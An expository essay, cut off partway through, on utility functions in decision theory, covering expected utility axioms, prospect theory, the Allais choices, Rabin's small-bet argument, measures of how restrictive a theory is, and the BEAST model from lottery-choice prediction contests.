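# Utility functions and behavioural prediction: when modelling people by what they want helps to predict, explain or serve them

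## What a utility function is, and three uses for it

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, so that we can model the person as choosing the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number if the options involve chance. The utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" in an older, moral sense, for the happiness or satisfaction they thought people ought to promote. An economist who fits a utility function to someone's purchases usually claims only to describe what those purchases appear to maximise. Economists and ethicists have long disagreed about whether such a function also tracks how well the buyer's life goes.

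People fit utility functions to forecast what someone will do, to explain why they do it, or to find out what would serve them. In an online argument in 2011, one participant conceded that somebody who only wants to predict human behaviour can probably do it better without a utility function. But the participant thought that to help a person get what they want, you have to model them as though they want something, and that this requires a utility function. Another participant replied that people want many things, some of which conflict at times, so a helper has to model several wants at once.

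Such conflicts are common. Imagine a man who illegally downloads expensive albums about half the time and feels bad afterwards, and buys them the other half and doesn't enjoy paying. Someone who had watched him long enough could probably predict his choice from the price, his mood, whether he is hungry and how rude his colleagues were that day. A forecaster should use all of that, but nobody trying to help him would conclude that he values piracy more when he is hungry. (His utility function could include hunger, but with enough such terms a function can fit any behaviour, which makes it hard to use as an explanation.) A commenter on *applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the same distinction by asking whether the sceptic doubts that a utility function can model human behaviour or that it can model human values.

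### From preferences to numbers

A preference relation records, for each pair of options A and B, whether a person likes A at least as much as B. A utility function u represents the relation by giving each option a number, so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. Some relations have no such function. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, u(tea) would have to be larger than itself. The preferences must be transitive, which rules out circles like this one, and complete, which means the person can compare any two options. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking of three drinks as well as 100, 2 and 1 do.

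Completeness is a stronger assumption on some accounts of preference than on others. Under revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness then holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, provided that the person has to pick something. Most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as an attitude, typically a judgement that one option is better than another, and a person may well have no such judgement about a given pair. The man with the album always ends up doing one thing or the other, but he may not think that option better.

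The economist Efe Ok proposed a representation of incomplete preferences that fits the reply about conflicting wants fairly well. It replaces the single utility function with a set of them, and A counts as better than B only if every function in the set ranks A higher. Where the functions disagree, the model doesn't rank the options, so it provides neither a forecast nor a recommendation.

Chance needs more structure. Write a lottery as a list of prizes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Its expected utility is the sum

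p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in A's place. Once someone has chosen the utility function's zero and unit, as on a thermometer, the person's preferences determine all its other values, so the function does more than rank the options.

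The theorem does not show that anyone satisfies the axioms, and it gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that its probabilities are objective chances, such as those of a fair coin. Other theorists use degrees of belief instead, which gives subjective expected utility. People don't have to calculate expected utilities in their heads for the theory to apply. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes rational agents as acting "as if" they maximised subjective expected utility, and treats the theory as a way of assessing the results of any decision procedure.

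People most famously break the independence axiom. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If u(0) is set to zero, the first preference means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) less than 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais, who devised similar choices, argued that making them need not be irrational.

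Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, keeps the shape of the sum and changes what goes into it. In its simplest form the value of a lottery is

π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + …

Here each x is a gain or a loss measured from a reference point, so a $60 bonus may count as a loss to someone who expected $100. The function v is typically steeper for losses than for gains, and π turns each probability into a decision weight. If the weight shrinks by a larger proportion when the probability falls from certainty to 80% than when it falls from 25% to 20%, the model reproduces both of the choices above. The person in this model still picks the option with the highest value, so prospect theory is closer to expected utility than to methods that don't assume maximising.

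### Fitting a function to one answer

Suppose a person is indifferent between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100 (with nothing otherwise). Economists call the $40 the lottery's certainty equivalent. Assume that the person maximises expected utility and that u(x) = x^a for some number a. Indifference then means

40^a = 0.5 × 100^a

Dividing both sides by 100^a gives 0.4^a = 0.5, so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 0.76. An exponent below 1 makes the curve flatten as the prize grows, which is how expected utility theory represents risk aversion.

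We can use that single number to predict what a lottery is worth to the person even if they have never expressed an opinion on it. For a 25% chance of $100, the certainty equivalent c solves c^a = 0.25 × 100^a, so c is $16. We can also get this answer without logarithms. A 25% chance of $100 is a 50% chance of a 50% chance of $100. Independence allows us to replace the inner 50% chance with the $40 that the person considers just as good, which leaves a 50% chance of $40. Under the power formula, a 50% chance of any prize is worth 40% of the prize, so a 50% chance of $40 is worth $16.

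The two steps rest on assumptions of different strength. Independence and a preference for more money over less imply only that the answer lies between $0 and $40. If each extra dollar also adds less utility than the last, the range narrows to between $10 and $20, whatever the curve's formula. The exact figure comes from the power formula, under which doubling every prize doubles the certainty equivalent, a property called constant relative risk aversion. The main alternative is constant absolute risk aversion, under which adding $10 to every prize adds $10 to the certainty equivalent. Both can be fitted to the single $40 observation, so it can't be used to choose between them, but their predictions differ. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the 25% chance is worth about $18. The gap grows with the stakes: a 50% chance of $200 is worth $80 under the power formula and about $63 under the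 alternative.

Real people also waver. Offered $45 or the 50% chance of $100 on ten different days, the person in the example might take the money on six or seven of them, while the model so far has them take it every time. A random utility model allows for this by giving each option i a utility of Vᵢ + εᵢ, where V is a fixed part and ε a random one. The random part can stand for passing whims or for whatever the observer failed to measure. If the ε's are independent draws from one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i follows the logit formula:

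P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

Let V be one tenth of an option's certainty equivalent in dollars (an arbitrary scale, for illustration). The sure $45 then has V = 4.5 and the lottery has V = 4.0, so the formula gives a 62% chance that the person takes the money. If the sure amount were $60, the chance would be 88%. In practice the analyst estimates the scale from the data, and more erratic choices give a smaller scale.

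### Predictors that do without utility

A behavioural predictor maps a situation directly to a forecast of the choice, without assuming that the person maximises anything. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes such predictors and utility models in a single framework. The analyst wants a rule that predicts a lottery's certainty equivalent from its prizes and probabilities. She chooses a set of admissible rules and searches it for the one with the smallest average error on the data. Economists tend to choose a small set with an interpretable structure, such as the power formula, which gives one rule for each value of a. (Liang labels this example constant absolute risk aversion, but the power formula has constant relative risk aversion.) Machine learning starts with sets large enough to approximate almost any pattern.

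The simplest behavioural predictor is a lookup table, which stores the average past answer for each lottery. If the data contain many answers for every lottery, no rule that uses the same description of the lotteries can do much better. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by simple questions, such as whether there is a negative prize, and predicts the average answer within each group. A neural network passes the prizes and probabilities through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. With enough units, a network with just one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous relationship over a bounded range.

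None of these methods requires prior knowledge about attitudes to risk, which helps when the economist's beliefs about those attitudes are wrong but is a handicap when data are scarce. A lookup table that holds only the person's $40 answer has no entry for the 25% chance of $100, and a random forest trained on that answer alone would return $40 for every lottery. A forest trained on thousands of lotteries can fill the gaps between them. It can also pick up habits that the power formula cannot represent, such as a different attitude to losses or a misperception of small probabilities.

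Such flexibility risks overfitting, where a rule fits chance patterns in the data at hand and then fails on new data. A lookup table with one answer per lottery makes no errors on the answers it stores, but that doesn't show it can predict others. To test a model out of sample, the analyst splits the data, fits the model on one part (the training set) and measures its errors on the other (the test set). With little data, she may prefer cross-validation, which cuts the data into, say, five parts, holds out each part in turn while fitting on the other four, and averages the five errors. Models with only a few parameters can hardly memorise anything, and economists have mostly judged them on the data used to fit them, but comparing them with a neural network requires held-out data.

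Testing on held-out data estimates a model's error only on new choices from the same source, where the same kind of people answer the same kind of question. It is harder to predict for other people, other options or a new policy, which is called transfer. The model that predicts best on held-out data may not predict best in these cases.

### What would count as success

A utility function used for prediction should have low error on new choices, and the analyst should say whether those choices come from the same source as the data used to fit it or from a different one. The error can rarely be reduced to zero. Liang observes that if people answer differently when the same lottery is worded differently, no model that uses only the prizes and probabilities can be right every time. The analyst can reduce this error by measuring the wording too.

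To explain choices is to give a true and informative account of what causes them. In Liang's example of economic development, a model that merely predicts which countries will escape poverty is less useful than one that identifies how they do it, because policymakers can use the mechanism in places where development might not otherwise have happened. A model can forecast accurately without giving a true account, as the $40 example can show. The person might instead value money in strict proportion to its amount, so that $100 is worth exactly twice $50, but treat a probability p as though it were p^1.32. A 50% chance then has a weight of 0.4, so the person again values the lottery at $40. With a 25% chance, the weight is 0.16 and the value is $16. The earlier model attributes the person's caution to how they value money, and this one attributes it to how they treat probabilities. Both make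 the same predictions for every lottery with a single prize, so an experimenter would need lotteries with two prizes to tell them apart.

An adviser has a practical reason to care which account is true. If somebody offers the person $45 for their 50% chance of $100, both models predict that they will sell. If extra dollars really do matter less to them as the prize grows, selling is a good deal for them. If they have misjudged the odds, the lottery is worth $50 to them given how they value money, and the adviser can help by explaining the odds before they sell.

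Help succeeds when it leaves the person better off by a defensible standard, which cannot be determined from their choices alone. For the man with the album, the standard could be what he does most often (a tie), how he feels afterwards (bad in both cases), or what he would decide after thinking it over calmly. These standards can disagree, and a fitted utility function reflects whichever one the analyst had in mind when choosing the data. A very accurate forecast of when he gives in would be just as useful to someone who wanted to tempt him as to someone who wanted to help him.

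## Explaining choices by utility: a function that fits everything, and small bets that no plausible one fits

We can explain everything a person does by a utility function if we choose the function afterwards. If we give 1 to each action the person took and 0 to every action they could have taken instead, they turn out to have maximised utility at every moment of their life. The same method works for a rock, with 1 for lying still and 0 for moving. It also works for a sneeze, if we credit the person with a strong desire to sneeze at exactly that second. In a 2011 argument over whether helping people requires a utility function, one participant called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Another defended it as a trivial proof that some utility function fits any behaviour.

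The defender was right that such a function exists, but nobody can write it down until the sneeze has happened, so it doesn't help to forecast the next one. It doesn't explain the sneeze either, because the only reason for giving sneezing utility 1 at that second is that the person sneezed.

Another construction, the wrapper, avoids the hindsight. It starts with any model M that forecasts what the person will do, such as a lookup table, a neural network or even a full simulation of their brain. In each situation, the wrapper runs M, assigns utility 1 to the action M forecasts and 0 to the others, and chooses the action with the highest utility. The result is a utility maximiser that makes the same forecasts as M and is hardly more complicated. Its accuracy comes from M, because deleting the steps that mention utility would leave every forecast unchanged. If M forecasts that the man who sometimes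 pirates albums will do so whenever he has skipped lunch, wrapping M adds that pirating has utility 1 on those days, but we learn nothing more about why he does it.

The wrapper's defender thought it useful for comparing different kinds of agents, such as a person and a machine, within one framework. But from comparing ones and zeros we learn only where the two agents act differently, which the unwrapped models already show.

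### Two attempts to rule the trivial function out

One critic objected that the sharpshooter function isn't a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because such a function must take every value in some interval and this one takes only two. But that requirement applies to the expected utilities of lotteries, not to the utilities of outcomes. If a lottery gives an outcome with utility 1 with probability p, and otherwise an outcome with utility 0, its expected utility is p, which can take any value from 0 to 1. An agent who always prefers the lottery with the larger p satisfies all four axioms. The preferences are complete and transitive because they follow the numerical order of p. Mixing a larger and a smaller p can give any value in between, as continuity requires, and mixing the same third lottery equally into both options never reverses their order, as independence requires.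 The function is therefore a legitimate utility function, though an empty one.

Preferring simple functions is more promising. A participant in the 2011 argument suggested giving every computable utility function a prior probability, higher for functions that a shorter program can compute, and then discarding those that conflict with what the person does. A list with a separate entry for each sneeze needs a very long program, so its prior would be low. When a critic asked for a proof that such lists would end up less probable than simpler functions, the participant answered that this was an informal observation about people, who mostly act for purposes others can understand. If such a list were the simplest description of someone, that person's behaviour would look random.

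That answer relies on further assumptions. Behaviour can be regular without having a purpose, as when someone always puts on the left shoe first. A short program can produce that habit, and a wrapper around the program is only a few lines longer, so a preference for short programs rules out the long lists but not the wrappers. To rule those out too, we have to assume something about how well the person pursues their goals, and a theorem about inferring rewards from behaviour shows that this assumption doesn't follow from simplicity. What counts as short also depends on the programming language.

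A utility function starts to give us predictions that could turn out wrong when it applies to outcomes instead of actions and stays the same from one situation to the next. Suppose a cook's past choices suggest that she likes sour dishes and dislikes bitter ones. If we know that tamarind makes a stew sour but not bitter, and that she knows this too, we can predict that she will use it, even if she has never cooked with it before.

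### How much behaviour a theory excludes

Economists can test whether any stable utility function could explain a person's purchases. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $5 on one apple and two loaves. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she spends $5 on two apples and one loaf. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket plus another apple for the same $5, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus another loaf for $5, which suggests the opposite. If she always prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both days.

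In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no circle of this kind, through any number of baskets, then some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good fits all of them. The condition that utility rises with quantity is essential, because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases. Afriat also proposed an efficiency index for people who narrowly fail the test. This shopper's index is 0.8, which means the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what she spent.

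Passing the test means little if she could hardly have failed it. If prices stay fixed and she spends all of an income that grows each year, each year's basket costs more than she could have afforded the year before, so her purchases cannot form a circle. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, point to experiments that guard against this by comparing real subjects' efficiency indices with those of randomly generated choices.

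In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observed choices that fit it minus the share of all possible choices that would have fitted it. If 90% of observed choices fit a theory, and 20% of all possible choices would have, the theory scores 0.7. The sharpshooter function fits all observed choices and all possible ones, so it scores 0.

Selten's score counts only exact fits, so it is nearly useless for formulas with adjustable numbers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains that the predictions of such a formula form a curve or surface with no volume in the space of possible behaviour. The formula therefore seems to exclude almost everything, even if the curve winds so tightly that it passes close to every point. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two outcomes, each a number between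 0 and 1. One theory requires the second outcome to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows any pair on a black square. Both allow half of all pairs, but every pair lies close to some black square, so the chessboard theory hardly excludes anything.

Their own measure, restrictiveness, takes account of how large the misses are. The analyst generates random behaviour that respects some background constraints, for example that people prefer better lotteries to worse ones. She then fits the theory to each random data set as closely as it will go, and compares its errors with those of a crude baseline:

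restrictiveness = average error of the theory's best fit / average error of the baseline

A theory that can fit any behaviour scores 0, and one that fits random behaviour no better than the baseline scores 1. In the example, the theory that orders the two outcomes scores about 0.30, and the chessboard theory scores about 0.02.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, a later form of prospect theory, using 25 lotteries with two prizes each. For gains, the theory has three adjustable numbers. One bends the value of money, as in the power formula, and the other two shape the decision weights. The baseline for comparison was each lottery's expected value. On nearly 9,000 real answers about what the lotteries were worth, the theory closed 95% of the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest achievable error. (Economists call this share the model's completeness,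 which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.) But on 100 sets of random answers the theory closed 71% of the gap on average, which gives a restrictiveness of 0.29. Liang reports 0.28 from a later version of the work. The theory would have closed most of the gap for almost any pattern of answers in which people prefer better lotteries, so its success with the real answers is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests.

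The score depends on how the analyst generates the random answers. Small changes to that procedure moved it between 0.17 and 0.41. It also depends on the lotteries. With three prizes the score rose to 0.50, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

Expected utility with the power formula is much more restrictive, at 0.81, but closes only 18% of the gap on the real answers. A version that keeps the value of money proportional to its amount and distorts only the probabilities closes 91%, with a restrictiveness of 0.49. The earlier example of someone valuing a 50% chance of $100 at $40 could be explained by how they treat the odds or by how they value money. On these lotteries, many of which have two prizes above zero, the explanation based on odds does much better.

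All these scores treat a theory as a formula whose parameters can take any value. Einsiedler argues that economists usually have more definite expectations, for example that prospect theory's value function for money is close to a straight line and that one of its probability-weighting parameters is well below 1. She drew parameter values from distributions calibrated on a meta-analysis of earlier research, and used them to predict the answers from the same experiment without fitting anything to those answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which prizes below a lottery's certainty equivalent get extra weight, kept 3%. The usual parameter values also excluded most of the behaviour that the formulas allow. So the claim that people follow prospect theory excludes little about two-prize lotteries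 unless it comes with approximate parameter values, in which case it excludes a great deal and still predicts fairly well.

### The Allais choices

Like the earlier choices between $3,000 and $4,000, the ones that Allais himself devised contradict expected utility whatever numbers we put in. He presented them in 1953 with prizes in francs, and later authors usually give them in dollars. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

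| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% feel much the same and $5 million is a lot more. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The preference for A over B means that

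u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). The preference for D over C means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), the reverse of the earlier inequality. No utility function for money can satisfy both.

The trouble comes from the table's column for tickets 12 to 100, which pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without that column, the two problems are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective expected utility, admitted that he first chose A and D. He then arranged the options by ticket, decided that he had made a mistake, and switched from D to C. Allais thought the original choices were not a mistake.

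We can still assign a utility function to people who choose A and D if we describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may feel worse than getting nothing in a draw they would probably have lost anyway. Treating these as two outcomes with different utilities removes the contradiction, and it is a believable account of what people dislike about option B. However, an analyst who may split outcomes at will can make any pattern of choice consistent, which is the sharpshooter's error again. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), would split an outcome only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one version to the other. This restores some content to the theory, but it makes it harder to read utilities off behaviour, because the analyst must first decide which preferences are rational.

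Researchers found the Allais choices by thinking about the theory, and machines can now find others. Liang describes a procedure by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan that searches for sets of choices a theory cannot accommodate. When applied to expected utility, the procedure found the Allais choices again, along with violations that nobody had documented. Human subjects then made the predicted violations in an experiment.

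### Turning down a coin flip

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin considered a more ordinary choice, refusing a small bet. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin flip that loses her $100 on tails and wins her $110 on heads, no matter how much money she had. The textbook explanation is that each extra dollar is worth slightly less to her than the last.

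Let w be her wealth. Her refusal means that the $110 she might gain is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

The value to her of one more dollar at wealth x is m(x). Dollars lose value as she gets richer, so each of the 110 dollars on the left is worth at least m(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars on the right is worth at most m(w − 100). So 110 × m(w + 110) is at most 100 × m(w − 100), which means the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh over this $210 range.

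An eleventh doesn't sound like much, but she would refuse the flip at every level of wealth, so the falls compound. Let m be the value of a dollar at her present wealth. The next $210 is worth at most 210m to her, the $210 after that at most 10/11 as much, and so on. Any gain, however large, is therefore worth at most

210m × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310m

Losses compound in the other direction. The first $210 she loses costs her at least 210m, the next $210 at least 1.1 times as much, and so on. Eight steps take her down by $1,680, at a cost of at least

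210m × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400m

So she must refuse a coin flip that risks $1,680 even if heads would pay her a billion dollars.

Rabin got the figure down to $1,000 by comparing blocks of money instead of single dollars. Let r be the value to her of the last $100 she owns. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth at most r. She would also refuse if she were $110 richer, so the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of r. The limit shrinks by the same factor for each further $110, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 11r. The last two blocks of $100 she owns are worth at least r each, the two below them at least 1.1r each, and the two below those at least 1.21r each. If the pattern continues for ten blocks, they are worth at least about 12.2r in total, so losing $1,000 takes away more value than any gain can add.

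Ordinary utility curves don't predict that people will refuse the small bet. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, a person with wealth w accepts the flip whenever (w + 110)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true for anyone with more than $1,100. Constant absolute risk aversion can produce the refusal at every wealth level, but then even someone just risk-averse enough to refuse would also reject any coin flip that risks more than about $760, however much they could win.

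Refusing the bet "at every wealth level" is only partly responsible for the strange result. *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours*, a post on LessWrong, gets one nearly as strange without that assumption. Its invented character, Neville, turns down a coin flip to lose $50 or gain $55 whenever he has less than $20,000, and may accept it above that. This means the value of a dollar to him falls by an eleventh with each extra $105, up to about $20,000. If Neville has $15,000, he has to refuse a coin flip to lose $1,500 or gain $150,000.

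Several readers of the post said they would refuse the small bet for reasons unrelated to the diminishing value of money. Someone who offers you a favourable bet may know something about the coin, and a bet of 50 cents against 55 isn't worth stopping to think about. Both are good explanations of real refusals. Another reader doubted that the large refusals are so absurd, and cited research by Shane Frederick in which a sizeable share of people preferred $500 for certain to a 15% chance of $1 million. The post's author replied that many people he knew would turn down the small bet and take the large one. The curve doesn't explain the choices of anyone who does this, but it would take more evidence to show that it fails for people in general.

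### Gains and losses instead of wealth

The derivation treats u as a function of everything the person owns. If she instead values each bet by the change it would bring, her refusal depends only on the values she gives to +$110, −$100 and no change. Her refusals at wealth levels of $20,000 and $300,000 then reflect the same three values, so they no longer imply a fall in marginal utility that compounds as wealth rises.

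Some economists argue that this is still expected utility, because the axioms don't specify whether prizes are changes in wealth or levels of it. Others reply that a person whose valuation depends on where she started has a reference point, which is the central departure of prospect theory. Whatever the model is called, two people who end up with the same wealth may now value it differently, and the analyst has to say what determines the zero point. The original problem can also return. Suppose she would also prefer a certain payment of $5,000 to a coin flip between $4,900 and $5,110, and would make the same kind of choice for every other certain payment. If her zero point stays at what she owned before, each of these choices adds curvature to a different part of the same utility function, and the curvature compounds as it did before.

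Loss aversion gives a simple explanation of the original refusal. If a lost dollar counts twice as much as a gained one, losing $100 counts as −200 and gaining $110 as +110, so she refuses. She still accepts a flip that risks $1,000 whenever heads pays more than $2,000, a degree of caution many people would recognise. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was the main cause of such refusals.

This explanation works only if she considers the bet on its own, which economists call narrow framing. A hundred of these flips together have an expected gain of $500 and about a 31% chance of ending in a loss. Someone who added up the flips before judging them would accept the package, even if she counted losses double. And because people already face many other risks, someone who considered a single flip together with those risks would often accept it too.

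Changing how the model treats probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories outside expected utility. The problem is therefore more likely to come from the use of final wealth than from the independence axiom. The Allais choices suggest the reverse, because they contradict expected utility even when everyone starts with the same wealth. Explaining both requires changing at least two things about the classical model, as prospect theory does.

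One reader of the LessWrong post concluded instead that if a client with $345,000 in the bank turned down such a bet, a decision analyst would start a long talk about the mathematics of risk rather than record the refusal as a considered preference. On this view, a utility curve for wealth remains a good guide to which bets to take, even though it describes people's actual choices badly.

### What kind of explanation a utility function gives

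The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of models that get the mental process wrong. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) he described an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he judges every angle exactly by eye and instantly calculates the paths of the balls from the formulas, though nobody thinks he does. The prediction works because he wouldn't be an expert unless his shots came out much as the formulas require. Friedman thought we should likewise judge the assumption that people or firms maximise something by its predictions, not by whether it describes how they decide.

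Friedman's standard leaves the mechanism unexplained. The formulas show which shot is best, and the player's years of practice explain why he usually plays it, but neither shows how he does it. The mechanism matters when conditions change, for example if the table slopes slightly. From the formulas, we would expect him to adjust immediately, but someone who knew how he had learned would expect a few bad shots first.

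Rabin's argument is a problem even by Friedman's standard, since a single curve can't predict both the small refusals and the large acceptances. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that we don't call Newtonian mechanics ridiculous because it breaks down near the speed of light, and that a model of small bets should be judged only on small bets. That is fair for prediction, but if we need one curve for bets of $100 and another for bets of $10,000, the diminishing value of money can't be why someone refused the small bet, because she has the same wealth in both cases.

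The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can take wants seriously without looking for a separate item in the head for each one. We adopt what he called the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a being really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. He anticipated the talking point about the rock with the example of a lectern. We could treat the lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but this would give us no new predictions.

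Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, down to the motions of his fingers as he placed an order. But they would miss that he could have placed the same order with different movements, by telephone for instance, and that the market would have responded in the same way. A very accurate behavioural predictor could miss such patterns too. Requiring a pattern that still holds when the details of the behaviour change is a better answer to the wrapper than requiring simplicity alone.

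If preferences merely represent choices, as in revealed preference theory, a utility function describes nothing in anyone's mind. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models make no claims about the brain, so brain scans cannot refute them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be judgements that compare options in every respect that matters to the person. He points out that we can infer these judgements from choices only if we also know what the person believes. A woman with a nut allergy who takes the walnut cake because she thinks it is plain sponge has not revealed a preference for an allergic reaction. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that if the best available theory of behaviour refers to mental states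 such as preferences, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those states as we have to believe in electrons and other unobservable entities in physics.

Gul and Pesendorfer's rule usefully excludes all mental states that never affect any choice, which are easy to invent. But the cake example shows that it excludes too much. Correcting the woman's belief would change what she does next, and we could not predict this from a summary of her past choices of cake. An economist can repair the summary by adding her information to the description of each choice, but the summary then includes some of what she believes.

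Kaj Sotala, who wrote *applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, wanted a model that also covers the process of deciding. He quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories don't account for hesitation, for preferences that change, or for the link between how long people deliberate and what they choose. Sotala recommended decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It begins as expected utility and changes one thing at a time. Take someone choosing between $45 and a coin flip for $100. At one moment she thinks about winning the $100, which pulls her towards the flip, and at the next about going home with nothing, which pulls her back. Her leaning P after each thought is

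new P = (1 − s) × old P + V

where V is the pull of the latest thought and s determines how fast earlier ones fade. She chooses when P reaches a threshold in either direction. The threshold is higher for important decisions, and P may start closer to one side because of habit or past experience. Consequences also attract more attention as she gets nearer to committing herself, with the attention to bad ones rising more steeply.

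Decision field theory makes predictions that expected utility does not. Close decisions should take longer, and people under time pressure should stick more often with what they already have, because time pressure lowers the threshold for deciding and so gives the starting point more influence. Expected utility is a special case of decision field theory, so the more general theory is more flexible when tested on choices alone. Data on decision times matter because they provide further tests that it could fail.

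Sotala was cautious in his claims about decision field theory, which he had come across two days earlier. He noted that it still assumes fixed values for the payoffs, although people's values change. Commenters replied that very simple models of rational buyers already predict how demand responds to prices, and that the tests of decision field theory they had seen used artificial laboratory tasks. Sotala conceded that a utility function can be a useful simplification in some situations. The simple model is probably the better choice for questions about petrol taxes, but it can't explain why shoppers dither.

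The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), argued that no single decision theory can guide people's choices, assess whether those choices are rational, and explain why people make them. The Allais choices illustrate one of the conflicts he had in mind. To explain why someone chose A and D, we may need to treat "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as a separate outcome, if she sees it that way. But when we assess her choices, we can't accept every such distinction on her word, or nobody would ever be inconsistent. Utility raises a similar conflict. If it merely summarises a person's preferences, it may help to systematise what she does, but it can't help her while she is still working out what to prefer.

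An economist might answer that we can keep the same formula and change the function to suit the purpose. One function would describe what a person does, and another what she would want after thinking it over. This is compatible with Bermúdez's conclusion, but it means giving up on fitting one function and using it for everything.

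## Predicting choices between lotteries: the contests

If a model only has to describe what people do, we can test it against others in a choice prediction competition. The organisers publish people's answers to one set of problems. Entrants use these to build a model of any kind, and the organisers score it on new problems whose answers the entrants haven't seen. Researchers mostly at the Technion in Israel ran two such contests on lotteries, CPC15 in 2015 and CPC18 in 2018. Both times the top entries built on BEAST, a model with no utility curve and no decision weights.

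### How BEAST forecasts a choice

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". Take a choice between 3 shekels for sure (option A) and an 80% chance of 4 shekels (option B), a small version of the earlier choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. In the model, as Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, set it out, a person chooses B if

[EV(B) − EV(A)] + [ST(B) − ST(A)] + e > 0

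EV is an option's expected value in plain money, so B starts 0.2 shekels ahead. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is a random error. The person imagines one outcome of each option at a time, using one of four "sampling tools":

- The unbiased tool draws from the stated probabilities. Four times in five it compares 4 shekels with 3, and otherwise nothing with 3.
- The uniform tool ignores the probabilities and treats all of an option's outcomes as equally likely, so B pays 4 half the time.
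- The pessimistic tool takes the worst outcome of each option, here nothing against 3. It applies only under certain conditions, which depend on how the two worst outcomes compare.
- The sign tool draws like the unbiased one but registers only whether a payoff is positive, zero or negative. Here it usually finds no difference.

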